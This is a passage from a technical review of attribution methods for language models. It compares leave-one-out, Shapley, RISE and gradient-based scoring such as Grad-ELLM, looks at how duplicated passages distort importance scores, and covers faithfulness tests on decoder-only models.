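RISE agrees with LOO from two copies onward, whereas the Shapley values always add up to 0.70. Sengupta and colleagues warn that an instruction repeated five times may get about five times the importance. The total doesn't grow that way here, but repetition can still increase a passage's share of it. If either of two different passages is enough for the answer, each gets 0.35. When the first passage is copied once, all three units get 0.233, so the first passage's total rises to 0.47 although the copy adds nothing new. Someone who plants text in a prompt could repeat it to make it look more influential.

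The right treatment depends on what the user plans to do. For someone who wants to shorten a prompt, a score of zero correctly indicates that one copy of the evidence can be deleted. But zeros for both copies would mislead an auditor who wants to know what the response relied on. Even someone shortening a prompt can safely delete only one copy, because deleting both removes the evidence.

Sengupta and colleagues also propose a method for choosing which units to keep, and it has the opposite fault. It always keeps the most recent units and ranks each older unit by how much information it adds to them. Two identical older units therefore get the same score, and the method can keep both if that score is high. Recalculating the scores after each choice would prevent this.

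Their appendix offers a better option for audits, scoring a group of units together. Treating the two copies as one group recovers their joint contribution. Exact copies are easy to group because software can find repeated text. Paraphrases are harder, and two passages that share only some of their facts don't fit neatly into one group.

### Removal and gradients on decoder-only models

Most current language models are decoder-only, meaning they generate text one token at a time and each position can draw only on earlier ones. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) compares explanation methods on two such models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, in both classification and open text generation.

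They first corrected the bias of soft comprehensiveness and sufficiency towards methods that give high scores throughout. In the version they use, a token's score is the probability of keeping its whole vector (for sufficiency) or setting it to zero (for comprehensiveness). Huang and Chan raise every score s to a power α, chosen so that the average equals a fixed target π:

average of s^α = π

They repeat the test for different values of π and summarize the results as the area under a curve. If a method gives every token a score of 0.9 and π is 0.5, α is about 6.6 and every token has a 50 per cent chance. Uniform scores then result in random masking, so a method can no longer do well just by giving every token a high score. Normalized AOPC, by contrast, rescales the result of a ranking and does not change the importance scores.

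This correction cannot change scores that are exactly zero, because zero raised to any positive power is still zero. If 82.6 per cent of the scores are zero, as with LOO on ChatGPT's stated confidence, the average cannot exceed 0.174 for any positive α. An analyst would have to add a small constant first, and the test result would then depend partly on that constant.

The tests also use a finer measure of the output than the probability of one token. Huang and Chan use the Hellinger distance between the two distributions P and P′ over all possible next tokens:

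H = √( ½ × Σ (√P(w) − √P′(w))² )

When a two-label classifier's probability falls from 0.9975 to 0.9820, H is 0.06, about four times the difference in probability. The square roots in H enlarge changes in small probabilities, which partly offsets saturation.

Huang and Chan's explanation method, Grad-ELLM, uses gradients. In each layer, every earlier token adds a vector to the position where the model predicts the next word. Grad-ELLM multiplies this vector by the gradient of the predicted token's logit, sets negative results to zero and combines the layers. It needs no altered texts. Because it measures what each token contributed during the actual run, it should give some credit to both copies of a repeated passage, whereas LOO gives them none. However, it does not distinguish words that count against the prediction from irrelevant ones.

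Grad-ELLM did well on comprehensiveness, while no method dominated on sufficiency. The comparison included several other gradient methods and Value Zeroing, a removal method that sets a token's internal representation to zero and measures the effect. The results give some support for using gradients to find tokens whose removal changes the output, in both classification and generation. They don't show that gradients are better in general, and the researchers who designed Grad-ELLM also designed the test.

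Shilpika and colleagues report a more favourable result for replacement, though only on text generation. They compared their score with occlusion, LIME, two gradient methods and ReAgent, which also replaces words with plausible alternatives. Their score was the best or close to it in most cases on four tests, including comprehensiveness, sufficiency and normalized AOPC. But they used only seven prompts and six models with at most 1.7 billion parameters. Their deletion test also replaces tokens instead of removing them, which may favour methods that do the same, as Pham and colleagues found with BERT.

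Huang and Chan test token removal both with attention weights recalculated after the removal and with the weights kept from the full text. This choice matters when evidence is repeated. If one copy of a passage is removed, recalculated attention can shift to the other copy, and the output may hardly change. Fixed attention prevents this shift, so the output should change if the model was using the missing copy. Running LOO both ways on prompts with and without duplicates would test this, and would help to separate passages the model did not use from those it used but could replace.
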